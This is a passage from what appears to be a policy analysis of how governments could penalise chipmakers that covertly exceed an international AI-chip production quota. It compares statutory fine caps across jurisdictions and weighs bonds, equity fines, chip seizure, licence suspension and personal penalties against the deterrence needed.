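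The cap therefore isn't the main reason European fines are low. Most of the companies were large groups, and the cartel involved a small part of their business, so the formula produced a fine that was a small percentage of total turnover. Advanced chipmakers are less diversified. If an authority counted all the products under the quota, the fine for the largest of them would exceed the cap in the first year.

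A $60 billion fine would also be more than all the fines the Commission imposed under Regulation 1/2003 between May 2004 and August 2024, which totaled just over €42 billion, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). Cartel fines worldwide came to $3.3 billion in 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *Global Cartel Fines Surge To Highest Level Since 2021*. Officials used to these amounts might hesitate to impose $60 billion even if a statute allowed it, which would be a political limit rather than a legal one.

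### Why lawmakers set caps

In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a heating-pipe cartel, the EU's Court of Justice said the 10 percent limit is meant to prevent fines that are out of proportion to a company's size, and fines that a company of that size foreseeably couldn't pay. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also bars criminal penalties that are disproportionate to the offence. EU courts apply a similar principle to competition fines, although Regulation 1/2003 classes them as non-criminal.

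Another reason for the cap is legal certainty. The chemical company Degussa complained that the law gave the Commission almost unlimited discretion over fines. A lower EU court rejected the complaint in 2006, partly because any company can work out its maximum fine from its own turnover. Without a maximum, that discretion would be harder to defend.

These are reasonable arguments for a cap, but they don't require setting it at 10 percent of turnover. A fine of four times the gain, or a fixed amount per excess wafer, is just as predictable for a company that counts its own wafers. Turnover is also a poor measure of what companies with margins like TSMC's can pay. A larger fine could be proportionate, because the security harm a chip quota is meant to prevent could be far greater than the harm from overpriced pipes.

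Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013), in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, repeat three objections to limiting fines to avoid bankruptcies, earlier made by Buccirossi and Spagnolo. A fine that ruins one company can deter violations in many other industries. An efficient bankruptcy can return the business to operation under new owners, who may be less inclined to break the law. And if courts spare companies that can't pay, companies have a reason to take on debt. The second objection is weaker for a leading fab, because very few companies could run one and a long interruption would hurt its customers.

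A better reason for a cap is that large fines can deter harmless activities when companies don't know whether the authorities will judge their conduct harmful. Bageri and colleagues cite work by Katsoulacos and Ulph in which the best fine can be as low as zero for this reason. Bageri and colleagues doubt that this matters for plain price-fixing, and it should matter little for a quota with a clear counting rule.

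### Fines that follow sales instead of gains

Bageri and colleagues identify three distortions that come from basing fines on sales. The first is that caps like the EU's are higher for companies active in many markets, so two companies that earned the same amount from the same violation could face very different maximum fines. If Samsung split off its chip division, for example, the new company's cap would be about a quarter lower than Samsung's is now. Bageri and colleagues doubt that companies often choose their markets because of the cap.

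The second distortion affects prices when the fine is a percentage of sales in the cartel's market. Let R(Q) be the cartel's revenue from selling a quantity Q, c the cost of making each unit and f the fraction of revenue that the authority takes as a fine. The cartel's expected profit is

(1 − p × f) × R(Q) − c × Q.

A cartel fined on its revenue behaves as if its costs had risen. It produces until the revenue from one more unit equals c / (1 − p × f), where c is the cost of a unit, p is the chance of being fined, and f is the fine as a share of revenue. In one simulation, buyers pay a price of 100 − Q when Q units are sold, and each unit costs 30 to make. Without a fine, a cartel that acts as a monopoly sells 35 units at a price of 65. With p at 0.4 and f at 0.3, it sells about 33 units at about 67, and consumers lose around 11 percent of their benefit from the product. A fine on profits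 would not change the cartel's best price, because the price that maximises profit also maximises any fixed share of it.

For a chip quota this distortion would be mildly useful, because a fine on covert sales encourages the violator to produce less, and a quota violator, unlike a cartel, does harm by producing too much. The effect is small. With the same p and f, a violator whose accelerators cost $10,000 each to make and sell for $40,000 would behave as if they cost about $11,400 to make. Even this effect disappears once the fine reaches a cap based on total turnover, because extra covert chips no longer increase the fine.

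The third distortion comes from differences in profit margins. Bageri and colleagues compared revenue with profit at companies that the Commission had punished for cartels. Revenue was 5.8 times profit at Nippon Electric Glass, 12 times at ExxonMobil and 117 times at Panasonic. A fine set at the same percentage of revenue could therefore be twenty times as large, relative to profit, for Panasonic as for Nippon Electric Glass. These ratios use each company's overall profit, not its profit from the cartel, so they show only roughly how large the distortion can be. Among chipmakers, the distortion favours Nvidia and TSMC over SMIC, which has a much lower margin.

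Bageri and colleagues would abolish caps. If that is politically impossible, they would link the cap to the cartel's profit or to consumers' losses, as American law does. They argue that economists can now estimate illegal profits well enough, since courts already rely on such estimates to award damages.

### Small fines for small violations

If a cap makes it impossible to deter large violations, the best fine for a small one may be below the maximum. Harold Houba, Evgenia Motchenkova and Quan Wen reach a similar result in *Legal Principles in Antitrust Enforcement* (2018). They model companies that compete repeatedly and can agree on prices, under a law that forbids fines large enough to bankrupt them. Because of this limit, some collusion always remains profitable. The best fines then make a low cartel price more attractive than a high one, and raising the minimum fine makes society worse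 off.

The same reasoning applies to a chipmaker that can hide up to 8,000 wafers. Hiding all of them earns it $6 billion. With the fine capped at $18.7 billion and p at 25 percent, it expects a profit of $1.3 billion, so even the maximum fine can't deter this run. Suppose the fine for hiding 4,000 wafers is only $5 billion. That run earns $3 billion, for an expected profit of $1.75 billion, so the company prefers it and makes half as many illegal chips. If lawmakers set a minimum fine of $8 billion, the expected profit from the smaller run falls to $1 billion and the company hides all 8,000 wafers.

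This is a poor second best for governments that want no covert chips at all. It also requires some knowledge of what each company could hide. If the maximum run were 20,000 wafers, its expected profit would be $10.3 billion, so even removing the fine for the smaller run wouldn't persuade the company to choose it.

Courts can preserve some marginal deterrence by treating a cap as the top of a scale. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held, in a case about a cement cartel, that the 10 percent limit in German law is the fine for the worst possible violation, and that judges should scale fines for lesser violations below it. Under the EU method, the Commission calculates a fine without regard to the limit and then cuts off the excess, so all violations above a certain size draw the same fine. The German reading keeps the fine rising with the size of the run, but it also lowers the fine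 for a serious run that isn't the worst imaginable.

### Ceilings in other laws

Other European laws also cap fines at a percentage of worldwide turnover. The Digital Markets Act of 2022, which covers the largest online platforms, sets the cap at 10 percent, or 20 percent for a repeat offence within eight years. The AI Act of 2024 sets its highest cap, for prohibited uses of AI, at 7 percent or €35 million, whichever is greater. A draft law on unfair online trade practices would allow fines of up to 6 percent, Foo and Biesemans reported in November (*EU threatens significant fines for unfair online trade practices*, 2026).

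The EU's Chips Act of 2023 applies directly to semiconductor makers but has much smaller penalties. A company that knowingly gives the Commission false information in a supply crisis risks a fine of up to €300,000. One that refuses to prioritize orders for critical products risks up to 1.5 percent of its daily turnover for each working day, or about $8 million a day for TSMC. The law was written to increase the supply of chips, so it has no penalty for making too many.

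China's Anti-Monopoly Law sets a higher cap. The authorities confiscate the illegal gain and add a fine of 1 to 10 percent of the previous year's sales. Since 2022, they can multiply that fine by two to five in especially serious cases, which raises the maximum to 50 percent of sales. The law doesn't specify whether worldwide sales count, but the authorities used sales within China when they fined the online retailer Alibaba in 2021.

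South Korea caps cartel fines at a percentage of sales of the products concerned. An amendment doubled that cap from 10 to 20 percent at the end of 2021. Switzerland also uses local sales. Its *Cartel Act Sanctions Ordinance* (droit-bilingue.ch, 2004) sets the limit at 10 percent of a company's Swiss turnover over three years, which might be almost nothing for a foundry with few Swiss customers.

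Taiwan's Fair Trade Act normally limits cartel fines to NT$50 million, or about $1.6 million, but allows fines of up to 10 percent of the previous year's sales in serious cases. The Foreign Trade Act, which covers strategic goods, sets a much lower limit. As amended in 2019, it caps the administrative fine for exporting controlled technology without permission at NT$3 million, or about $94,000.

In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 limits a criminal fine to $1 million per violation. The civil maximum is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. If the example run is sold as finished accelerators, twice the value is $40 billion, but a foundry that sells the covert wafers for $400 million risks only $800 million. Because the fine is twice what the foundry receives, a higher price for the wafers makes the fine a stronger deterrent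 only if the chance of punishment is above about one half.

The next table applies these ceilings to a company the size of TSMC today that makes the $15 billion run and sells the accelerators itself. It assumes that the Chinese rule would use worldwide sales and that the Korean rule would count only the covert chips.

| Ceiling | Largest payment, in billions of dollars | Deters if p is above |
|---|---|---|
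| Taiwan's strategic goods fine, for one violation | 0.0001 | never |
| South Korea, 20 percent of sales concerned | 4.0 | never |
| EU draft law on online trade, 6 percent | 11.2 | never |
| EU AI Act, 7 percent | 13.1 | never |
| EU competition law, 10 percent | 18.7 | 80 percent |
| Digital Markets Act, repeat offence, 20 percent | 37.4 | 40 percent |
| US export controls, twice the transaction | 40.0 | 37.5 percent |
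| China, 50 percent plus the gain | 108.5 | 14 percent |

None of these laws forbids a company to exceed a production quota. The EU guidelines even place agreements between competitors to limit output among the most serious violations of competition law, so a government that imposed a chip quota would have to make sure that obeying it was legal. The ceilings therefore mainly show what legislatures have been willing to accept.

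The most important law for a fab is usually that of the country where it stands, because that government can send in inspectors and seize the machines. Most of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, where the strategic goods law has a tiny maximum fine and applies to exports, not to production. Korean law would matter for memory and for Samsung's processors, and American law for Intel and TSMC's plants in Arizona. SMIC would be subject to the highest ceiling in the table, 50 percent of turnover, but for a company of its size that is only about $6.4 billion. Even if the authorities also took back the gain, they would need a 70 percent chance of catching a $15 billion run to deter it.

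### American limits on fines

American criminal law usually limits a company's fine to twice the gain, as described earlier. The federal sentencing guidelines, which advise judges on fines, can recommend a higher one. The court starts from a base fine, which can be the company's gain, and multiplies it according to a "culpability score". The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *§8C2.6. Minimum and Maximum Multipliers* (2006) lists multipliers from 0.05 for the least culpable companies to 4 for the most culpable.

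Under the guidelines, a company starts with five points and receives five more if it has at least 5,000 employees and a senior manager took part. At ten points, the fine should be between two and four times the base. For the $15 billion run, that is $30 billion to $60 billion, and the upper end is the fine needed to deter the run at p = 0.25. But the statutory maximum of twice the gain is $30 billion, so the judge could impose only the lowest fine in the range.

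The guidelines also allow a lower fine for a company that is unlikely to be able to pay the minimum, even in instalments, which can normally run for up to five years. The reduction may not be larger than the company needs to survive. TSMC could pay $30 billion over five years from a small part of its profits, so it would receive no reduction. SMIC would make only about $8.5 billion in profit over five years at its current rate, so a court would probably reduce its fine a great deal. If a company operates mainly for a criminal purpose, the court should set the fine high enough to take everything it owns, which could be useful against a reseller set up to trade in illegal chips.

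The EU rule on inability to pay is stricter. The company must show that the fine would seriously endanger its survival, that insolvency would make its assets lose much of their value, and that special economic and social circumstances exist. A chipmaker might fail the second condition if a new owner could keep its fab running, but might meet it if its engineers would leave and its machines would be worth little elsewhere. Gentile and colleagues found that the Commission rarely grants these reductions and publishes little about those it grants.

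The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution also forbids "excessive fines". In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a fine violates this clause if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. Hosep Bajakajian had committed a crime by trying to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the government wanted to keep all of the money. The Court ruled by five votes to four that taking the whole sum would be unconstitutional, because the money was lawfully his, his failure to report it did little harm, and the sentencing guidelines allowed a fine of at most $5,000.

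In *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco* (1989), the Supreme Court left open whether the clause protects companies at all. Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that it does, and that a company's ability to pay is relevant to whether a fine is excessive. That case involved a motel company that owed $841,200 in fines for operating without workers' compensation insurance.

A fine of four times the gain for deliberate, concealed overproduction would probably survive this test, especially if the legislature had found that extra chips threaten national security. Under *Bajakajian*, judges should respect the legislature's view of how serious an offence is, so a high statutory maximum is some evidence that a high fine is not excessive. A fine of twenty times the gain, which deterrence requires at p = 0.05, would be much easier to challenge. The multiple is that high to make up for other violators who escape,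 but the constitutional test concerns the gravity of this defendant's offence. In separate cases about punitive damages, the Supreme Court has held that awards of ten or more times the victim's loss are rarely constitutional.

### Could a treaty set a higher ceiling?

One objection is that a quota needs new laws anyway, and those laws could include a higher cap. South Korea raised caps on fines in 2021, and China did so in 2022. The 10 percent cap is a convention, and governments willing to limit the world's supply of AI chips might well be willing to set a higher one.

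How far the cap would have to rise depends on how likely inspectors are to catch the run. To deter the $15 billion run at p = 0.25, TSMC's cap would have to be 32 percent of turnover, or 24 percent if the authorities also took back the gain, both below China's maximum. At p = 0.05, the cap would have to be 160 percent. SMIC's would have to be about 470 percent even at p = 0.25, and SMIC could not pay that. No single percentage of turnover suits both companies, so a multiple of the gain or a fixed fine per wafer would work better than a higher turnover cap. A law could also treat each month's excess production as a separate infringement with its own cap. Under a 10 percent rule, a run spread over twelve months could then bring fines of up to 120 percent of a year's turnover.

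Treaties seldom specify the size of fines. The OECD's convention against bribing foreign officials, for example, requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties but leaves the amounts to each country. A 2024 EU directive on sanctions breaches goes further, requiring each member state to set the maximum fine for the most serious company offences to at least 5 percent of worldwide turnover or €40 million. A quota treaty could require a much higher maximum in the same way, but the governments that host the largest chipmakers would have to agree, and they would have the most to lose from a ruinous fine.

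Revising an existing law can also be slow. The European Commission began evaluating Regulation 1/2003 in 2022. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to propose changes to the regulation, including its fining powers, in the third quarter of 2026, with member states agreeing on them from 2027.

A quota law written from scratch would avoid part of this delay if its drafters didn't copy the familiar 10 percent cap. They would have to set the cap before any violation, because EU and American law both forbid increasing a criminal penalty for something a company has already done. If the first large covert run showed that the cap was too low, a higher cap would apply only to later runs.

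## The case for backing fines with other penalties

If a government's fines are too small to deter a violator, it could take other things from the company: a deposit, new shares, the chips it made covertly, or its licence to produce. Most supporters of these measures would use them alongside fines. For instance, Boyd (2002), in *Financial responsibility for environmental obligations*, says that making polluters prove they can pay is an important complement to liability. The measures get around different limits on fines, so a government may need several.

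### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

One way to deal with companies that can't pay fines is a minimum-asset rule, which would let a company make advanced chips only if its assets exceeded its debts by at least a set amount. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyses when such rules are worthwhile for activities that might harm other people.

People in the model differ in their wealth and in how much they gain from the activity. In one example, the activity has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that does 100 of harm, so it is worthwhile only for people who gain more than 10. Two thirds of people would gain 5 and the rest would gain 15. Anyone with assets below 50 expects to pay less than 5 for accidents, so they take part even if they would gain only 5. If the law requires assets of 50, the people who would gain only 5 stay out,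 either because they are too poor to qualify or because they have too much to lose.

The rule also shuts out poorer people who would have gained 15, although society would be better off if they took part. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm.

Under a chip quota, an asset requirement could exclude a smaller manufacturer that would have obeyed. Deterring the $15 billion run at p = 0.25 takes $60 billion of assets that a court can reach. TSMC has several times that much, but SMIC has $35 billion of equity and would lose the right to make even the chips that the quota allows. The rule could instead require $3 million of assets for each wafer that a company could plausibly hide. SMIC would then qualify if inspectors were confident that it couldn't hide more than about 11,700 wafers. Shavell adds that a high requirement does less damage when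 companies can raise new capital to meet it.

A minimum-asset rule gets around the ability-to-pay ceiling. It would also stop a company from borrowing against its fabs and paying the cash to shareholders before a covert production run, provided that regulators checked its accounts often. But it would not raise the legal ceiling. TSMC already has far more than $60 billion in assets, and a turnover cap would still limit its fine.

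Many such laws let companies buy liability insurance instead of holding the assets themselves. Shavell gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay only $1,000. With compulsory cover of $500,000, the premium alone is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. If the insurer can observe how careful its customers are, it charges careless ones more, which gives them a reason to take more care. If it can't, insurance makes them less careful, because the insurer pays for the harm.

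An insurer could help prevent honest miscounts, since it would want to audit wafer records before setting a premium. Insuring deliberate breaches would defeat the purpose of the fine. Suppose a chipmaker can make $15 billion from an over-quota run, and an insurer promises to pay the $60 billion fine if inspectors find it. If the insurer can't tell which customers plan to cheat, it charges them all the same moderate premium, and a cheat keeps most of the $15 billion whether or not the run is found. If it can tell, it will charge a cheat at least the expected fine of $15 billion. The run then earns nothing, and the insurer has knowingly helped to plan a crime. Shavell notes that the law already bars insurance against criminal fines and some civil penalties.

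### Performance bonds

A performance bond is money or securities that a company deposits in advance and loses if it breaks the rule. American law already requires some form of financial assurance for landfills, oil tankers, offshore platforms, nuclear plants and mines, according to Resources' *Show Me the Money*.

Smith (2022), in *Can environmental bonds manage policy-induced risks?*, points out that the authorities can collect a bond without proving fault. The company loses it if a specified outcome occurs within a set time. For a quota, that outcome could be a wafer count above the limit. Suppose inspectors have a 70 percent chance of discovering a covert run, and prosecutors then have a 70 percent chance of proving it was deliberate. A fine that depends on both steps has to be about $31 billion to deter the $15 billion run. If the count alone were enough to collect the bond, the chance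 of the company losing it would be 70 percent, and a bond of about $21 billion would deter the run.

The drawback of a bond is that an honest manufacturer could lose money through a miscount, which is a good reason to take the bond in proportion to the excess. At $3 million per wafer, a manufacturer that miscounted by 50 wafers would lose $150 million.

At p = 0.25, the bond for the $15 billion run is $60 billion. If we assume that the company's capital costs 8 percent a year and the deposit earns 4 percent in government bonds, tying up the money costs a net 4 percent, or $2.4 billion a year. That is about 2.5 percent of TSMC's current profit. If the deposit earned no interest, the cost would double to $4.8 billion. The table uses the 4 percent net cost and gives amounts in billions of dollars.

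| p | Bond needed | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 12 |

Unlike a fine, a bond costs a company money even if it never cheats. This gives honest chipmakers a reason to welcome better inspection, since raising the probability of detection, p, from 25 to 50 percent would save TSMC $1.2 billion a year in bond costs.

The deposit need not be cash. Mackie and Besco (2020), in *Rethinking the Function of Financial Assurance for End-of-Life Obligations*, list several alternatives that energy companies use, including bank guarantees, letters of credit, parent company guarantees and "self-bonds". With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the authority and then claims the money back from the company, so the company still bears the loss and the bank has a reason to monitor the company. A self-bond is only the company's promise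 to pay, so it adds almost nothing to a fine. Malone and Winslow (2018) argue that the bankruptcies of large American coal companies showed the weakness of self-bonds.

A bond held outside the company avoids the ability-to-pay ceiling, because the company can't hide the money or give it to shareholders. It also helps with the political ceiling. If a bank in a third country holds TSMC's deposit, the authority can collect without the Taiwanese government's help. The legal ceiling may still apply. A legislature could call the loss of a bond a licence condition instead of a fine, but the US Supreme Court's *Bajakajian* ruling, described earlier, limited the forfeiture of money that the government already held.

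*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) identifies moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions as the main problems with bonds. Liquidity is the obvious problem for SMIC, whose total assets are less than $60 billion. Moral hazard could affect the authority as well as the chipmaker, because an agency that keeps forfeited bonds profits from finding a violation. An independent tribunal could decide whether the company loses the money, and a different body could receive it.

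A bond also limits the total penalty. At $3 million per wafer, a $60 billion bond covers the first 20,000 wafers over the quota, and the company loses nothing more for any wafers beyond those.

### Fines paid in new shares

In *Crime and the Corporation*, John Coffee (2022) proposes to solve the deterrence trap by collecting the fine in shares. A court would order the company to issue new shares to a fund that compensates crime victims, and the fund's trustee would then sell them. Suppose a company was worth $20 billion before the crime became public, and the court wants to fine it $4 billion. The fund must end up with 20 percent of all the shares. If there are already 100 million shares, the company issues another 25 million, which is 20 percent of the new total of 125 million. The old shareholders now own 80 percent of the same business.

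In general, if a company has n shares and the fund should own a fraction f of the new total, the company issues

n × f / (1 − f).

An equity fine is paid in shares instead of cash, so the company can still pay its workers, suppliers and lenders. This avoids most of the harm to workers and creditors that concerns Atkinson. A court that would never order TSMC to pay $60 billion in cash might therefore be willing to order it to pay that amount in shares.

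An equity fine can also draw on profits that the company hasn't yet earned, because a share's price reflects the earnings investors expect over many years. If we assume that investors value TSMC at 20 times its current yearly profit of $95 billion, its shares are worth $1.9 trillion. A $60 billion fine would take about 3 percent of them, and a $300 billion fine, which is more than all of TSMC's assets, would take about 16 percent. In principle, an equity fine could therefore deter the $15 billion run even if the chance of detection were only 5 percent. An equity fine would be nearly useless against a failing chipmaker whose shares are worth very little.

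Lawmakers would still have to authorise a large enough fine. Coffee suggests that a statute might limit equity fines to twice the gain or the victims' loss. A fine of twice the gain deters only if p is above one half, so although the company could pay more, the legal ceiling would again limit deterrence. Courts would also need the power to create shares. Coffee proposes giving American courts this power by amending state company law, which would work for Intel but not for TSMC, a Taiwanese company. According to Coffee, Scotland and Australia have studied the idea and drafted legislation, but the United States is unlikely to adopt it.

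The most common objection is that dilution punishes shareholders who did nothing wrong. Coffee replies that the cost of deterrence has to fall on somebody. Institutions such as pension funds and index funds own, on average, more than 70 percent of the stock of large American public companies, and together they could replace the directors. But Coffee also says these investors gain little from watching any single company, since they own thousands of stocks. A 3 percent dilution of TSMC would barely change the value of such a portfolio. It might matter more to managers who have much of their wealth in the company's shares.

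Professor David Whyte has made a similar case in Britain. He argues that companies can absorb cash fines by raising prices or cutting costs, according to Ethical Consumer. A chipmaker under a binding quota already charges as much as buyers will pay, so cost cuts are the greater worry.

Valuing the shares is another difficulty. Coffee would use the share price from before the crime became public, so that bad publicity doesn't increase the number of new shares. But the price can change a lot afterwards. If the AI boom ended and TSMC lost half its value, a stake worth $60 billion on the day of the ruling would be worth $30 billion. Managers who expected such a fall would fear the fine less.

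Equity fines work worst for state-owned companies. If a state-owned chipmaker issues new shares to a public fund in its own country, ownership only moves from one part of the government to another. An international fund could hold the shares instead, but a government would probably refuse to give foreigners part of a company it considers strategic. This matters for SMIC, whose largest shareholders include Chinese state-backed companies. A company with no listed shares would also have no market price on which to base the fine.

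### Seizing the chips and the money from them

If inspectors find the covertly made chips before the manufacturer sells them, the authorities can seize them. The manufacturer then earns nothing from the run and loses what it spent on production.

Let K be that production cost, which is $5 billion in the example, since each of the 500,000 accelerators costs $10,000 to make. If the manufacturer escapes detection, it gains G. If it doesn't, it loses K and pays an additional fine F. The run is unprofitable when

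p × (K + F) > (1 − p) × G, or equivalently F > G × (1 − p) / p − K.

If G is $15 billion and p is 0.25, the additional fine has to be $15 billion × 3 − $5 billion = $40 billion, compared with $60 billion without seizure. The $20 billion difference is the market value of the chips and does not depend on p, as the table (in billions of dollars) shows.

| p | Fine needed without seizure | Fine needed with seizure before sale |
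|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 300 | 280 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 0 |

Seizure therefore helps most when inspection is already good. If the probability of detection were 75 percent, the authorities wouldn't need a fine at all. For a company of TSMC's size, with fines capped at 10 percent of turnover, adding seizure lowers the detection probability needed for deterrence from 80 percent to about 39 percent.

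If there is only an even chance that the chips are still unsold when inspectors discover the run, seizure reduces the needed fine by half as much, and the fine needed at p = 0.25 is $50 billion. The authorities can make up the difference by taking all the money from any sale, which costs the violator the same $20 billion as losing the chips. Taking only the profit leaves a needed fine of $45 billion. Seizing unsold chips is more reliable, though, because the violator may have already spent the money from a sale.

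The authorities could also seize chips from buyers. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that each high-performance chip get a cryptographic identifier at the factory and an entry in a central registry. Customs officers would check shipments against the registry and seize undeclared hardware, and suppliers could refuse firmware updates to buyers who broke the rules. Buyers who knew this would pay less for an unregistered chip. If a buyer expected a 30 percent chance of losing a $40,000 accelerator soon after buying it, it would pay at most $28,000. The gain from the run would then fall from $15 billion to $9 billion, and the fine needed at p = 0.25 to $36 billion.

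Seizure works even against a reseller that could not pay a large fine, because the reseller still has the chips. It should also meet less political resistance than a ruinous fine, since it doesn't affect the violator's legal customers. It also keeps the chips away from AI developers, which is the purpose of the quota. But the chips are hard to find, because accelerators are small and valuable enough to smuggle, and the country where they end up may want to keep them. A government that seizes chips may also want to use them, so a treaty would have to require their destruction or count them against that country's next quota.

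### Suspending the production licence

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose suspending a chipmaker's licence, which would reduce the company's profit without requiring it to pay anyone. Because the law caps fines based on turnover, a suspension could cost the company far more than the largest fine allowed.

TSMC currently earns about $112 billion a year in revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometre processes. At its latest gross margin, that is about $6.2 billion of gross profit a month, so a ten-month suspension would cost TSMC a little over $60 billion. This is a rough estimate. The loss could be larger, because TSMC would still pay wages and its idle machines would still lose value, or smaller, if customers wait and place the same orders later.

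A suspension would also hurt customers by cutting off more than $9 billion of wafers a month, which they turn into products worth several times as much. Nvidia, for example, has revenue of about $39 billion a month and no factories of its own to make chips once its stocks run out. Most of the damage would fall on companies that have nothing to do with AI, since the largest AI chip designers use only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic dies.

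A government could suspend only the licence to make AI chips, which would spare phone makers. But if AI chips account for 12 percent of TSMC's advanced wafers, TSMC would lose about $9 billion a year in gross profit, and the suspension would have to last nearly seven years to cost it $60 billion. It is therefore hard to design a suspension that costs TSMC a lot without harming bystanders such as phone makers.

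Suspension avoids the legal ceiling and doesn't depend on the company having cash, but it is still subject to the political ceiling. If TSMC's managers expect governments to give in after a month, they will treat the threat as a loss of about $6 billion, however long the official sentence. Permanent revocation would be even harder to carry out. Coffee says that taking away a company's right to exist would hurt innocent and powerless people far more than any current penalty does. Suspension also does little to deter a company with no profits to lose.

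Two other measures work similarly. Cutting the violator's later quotas would reduce its legal sales, and buyers would still get the same number of chips if rivals received the lost share. ASML and other toolmakers could stop servicing the violator's machines, which would eventually disable its advanced production lines even if its own government refused to suspend the licence.

### Dividing the penalty between the company and its staff

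In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) argue that the state has reason to punish employees even when the company already pays for the harm, because a company can do little to its own staff beyond dismissing them and withholding pay. The state can often collect more, because people who face jail for not paying a fine will use up their savings and borrow from relatives.

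In one example, an accident does $500,000 of harm. The chance of an accident in a given year is 4 percent if the worker is careless and 1 percent if the worker takes care, which costs the worker $2,000. Nobody will do the job for less than $30,000 a year, after any cost of care. If the company pays the worker nothing in a year with an accident, it must offer $32,323 in other years to attract a careful worker. But on those terms the worker would expect to earn $31,030 by being careless and only $30,000, after the cost of care, by being careful, so the worker will be careless.

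Now suppose the state also fines the worker $100,000 after an accident. The company has to raise the wage to $33,333 to compensate for this risk, but a careless worker expects only $28,000, so the worker takes care. The company's total cost per worker, including its own liability, falls from $50,000 to $38,000. It falls to $37,000 if the state reduces the company's liability by the amount of the worker's fine, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend. Raising the company's liability above the full harm wouldn't have helped, because the company was already doing all it could to make the worker careful.

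This fits a chipmaker that wants to obey the quota but whose fab manager is tempted to exceed it for a bonus. It fits badly if the directors order the covert run, since they can pay employees to take the risk. Suppose 50 employees know about the run and each wants $2.5 million to accept a 25 percent chance of a personal penalty. Paying them would cost the company $125 million, less than 1 percent of its $15 billion gain. Each would have to demand $300 million to use up the whole gain.

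Personal penalties could do more by frightening people into reporting violations. If 50 people know about an over-quota production run and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 64 percent. A company can't reimburse an executive for a prison sentence, but Coffee warns that senior executives are much harder to identify and prosecute than the company itself.

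A result in Pommey's *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (2020) seems to contradict Polinsky and Shavell. In the main model, an owner hires a worker to prevent accidents, and a regulator divides a fixed total fine between them. If the worker might be unable to pay, the best policy puts the whole fine on the owner, because any part the worker can't pay goes uncollected and the two together then face a smaller expected penalty.

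In the chip example, suppose the state assigns 10 percent of a fine slightly above $60 billion to the managers responsible, who can pay only $50 million between them. The state can then collect about $54 billion. At p = 0.25, the expected penalty falls to $13.5 billion, and a run that the undivided fine would have deterred becomes profitable.

The two results are compatible if the state adds personal penalties to the company's fine instead of subtracting them from it. Polinsky and Shavell reduce the company's liability to keep its products from becoming too expensive, but that concern matters little for deliberate overproduction, which the government wants to eliminate. Pommey also allows an exception when the owner can't pay the whole fine, because the worker's money can then add to the total. The state could also make the owner pay whatever the worker can't, and then the original division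 of the fine between them would no longer matter.

Pommey reaches a different conclusion when two partners both have to prevent the accident and both may be unable to pay. If the regulator puts most of the fine on one partner, they can arrange for the other to keep the money. The best policy divides the fine almost equally, with a larger share for the richer partner. A foundry and a designer that planned a covert run together could shift money in the same way, which supports fining both.

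Coffee suggests that courts limit a convicted company's top executives to a modest amount of stock-based pay for a set period. The limit would also apply to executives outside the offender's chain of command, who would otherwise have little reason to report a colleague. It would also restrict bonuses that reward risk-taking. Coffee's example is the drug company Valeant, whose chief executive received about 407,000 shares if shareholders' three-year returns reached 15 percent, three times as many if they reached 45 percent, and none below 15 percent. The company raised some drug prices by 600 percent or more. The best executives might leave a company whose stock-based pay was limited, but Coffee thinks many have skills that are worth less elsewhere. Coffee is more worried that prosecutors would lack the bargaining power to insist on the limit.

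### How the penalties add up

Combining moderate penalties can deter a run that none of them would deter alone. At p = 0.25, deterring the $15 billion run requires a total loss of $60 billion. If the authorities seize the chips before sale, a company of TSMC's size loses $20 billion. A fine at the 10 percent cap adds $18.7 billion. The remaining $21.3 billion could come from suspending the company's advanced production for about three and a half months, or from forfeiting a bond of that size, which would cost about $850 million a year to maintain.

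This is easier to imagine than a $60 billion fine, but the values of the penalties can't always be simply added together. A long suspension would lower the share price and with it the value of an equity fine. Judges might also consider the penalties together when deciding whether a punishment is excessive. All of these penalties also depend on detection. If p were 5 percent, seizure and the capped fine would leave $261 billion for a suspension to cover, which would take about three and a half years.

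Seizure and a fine that took everything else SMIC owned would deter the run if p were above 30 percent. With the fine alone, p would have to be above 43 percent. A bond or a minimum-asset rule would help keep money available to pay the fine, but it couldn't increase what SMIC has to lose. If p were too low for these penalties to deter the run, regulators would have to improve inspection or reduce the number of wafers SMIC could hide.

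## How fines on cartels and chipmakers have compared with the gains

No government has fined a company for breaking a chip quota, so the best evidence on how fines compare with gains comes from cartels. Cartel members also break a clear rule in secret for profit, and economists have spent decades estimating how much cartels gain, how often the authorities catch them and how much they pay in fines. Economists still disagree about whether the fines are large enough, mainly because they use different formulas for how large a fine must be to deter.

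### American penalties

In one of the most pessimistic estimates, Lande and Connor studied 75 cartels in *Cartels As Rational Business Strategy* and concluded that American penalties are only 9 to 21 percent as large as they should be. Those penalties include much more than criminal fines on companies. Companies also pay restitution, their managers face fines, house arrest and prison, and buyers can sue for three times their losses (American Antitrust Institute, 2014). Connor and Lande reviewed earlier research and put the chance that a cartel is caught and punished at 20 to 24 percent.

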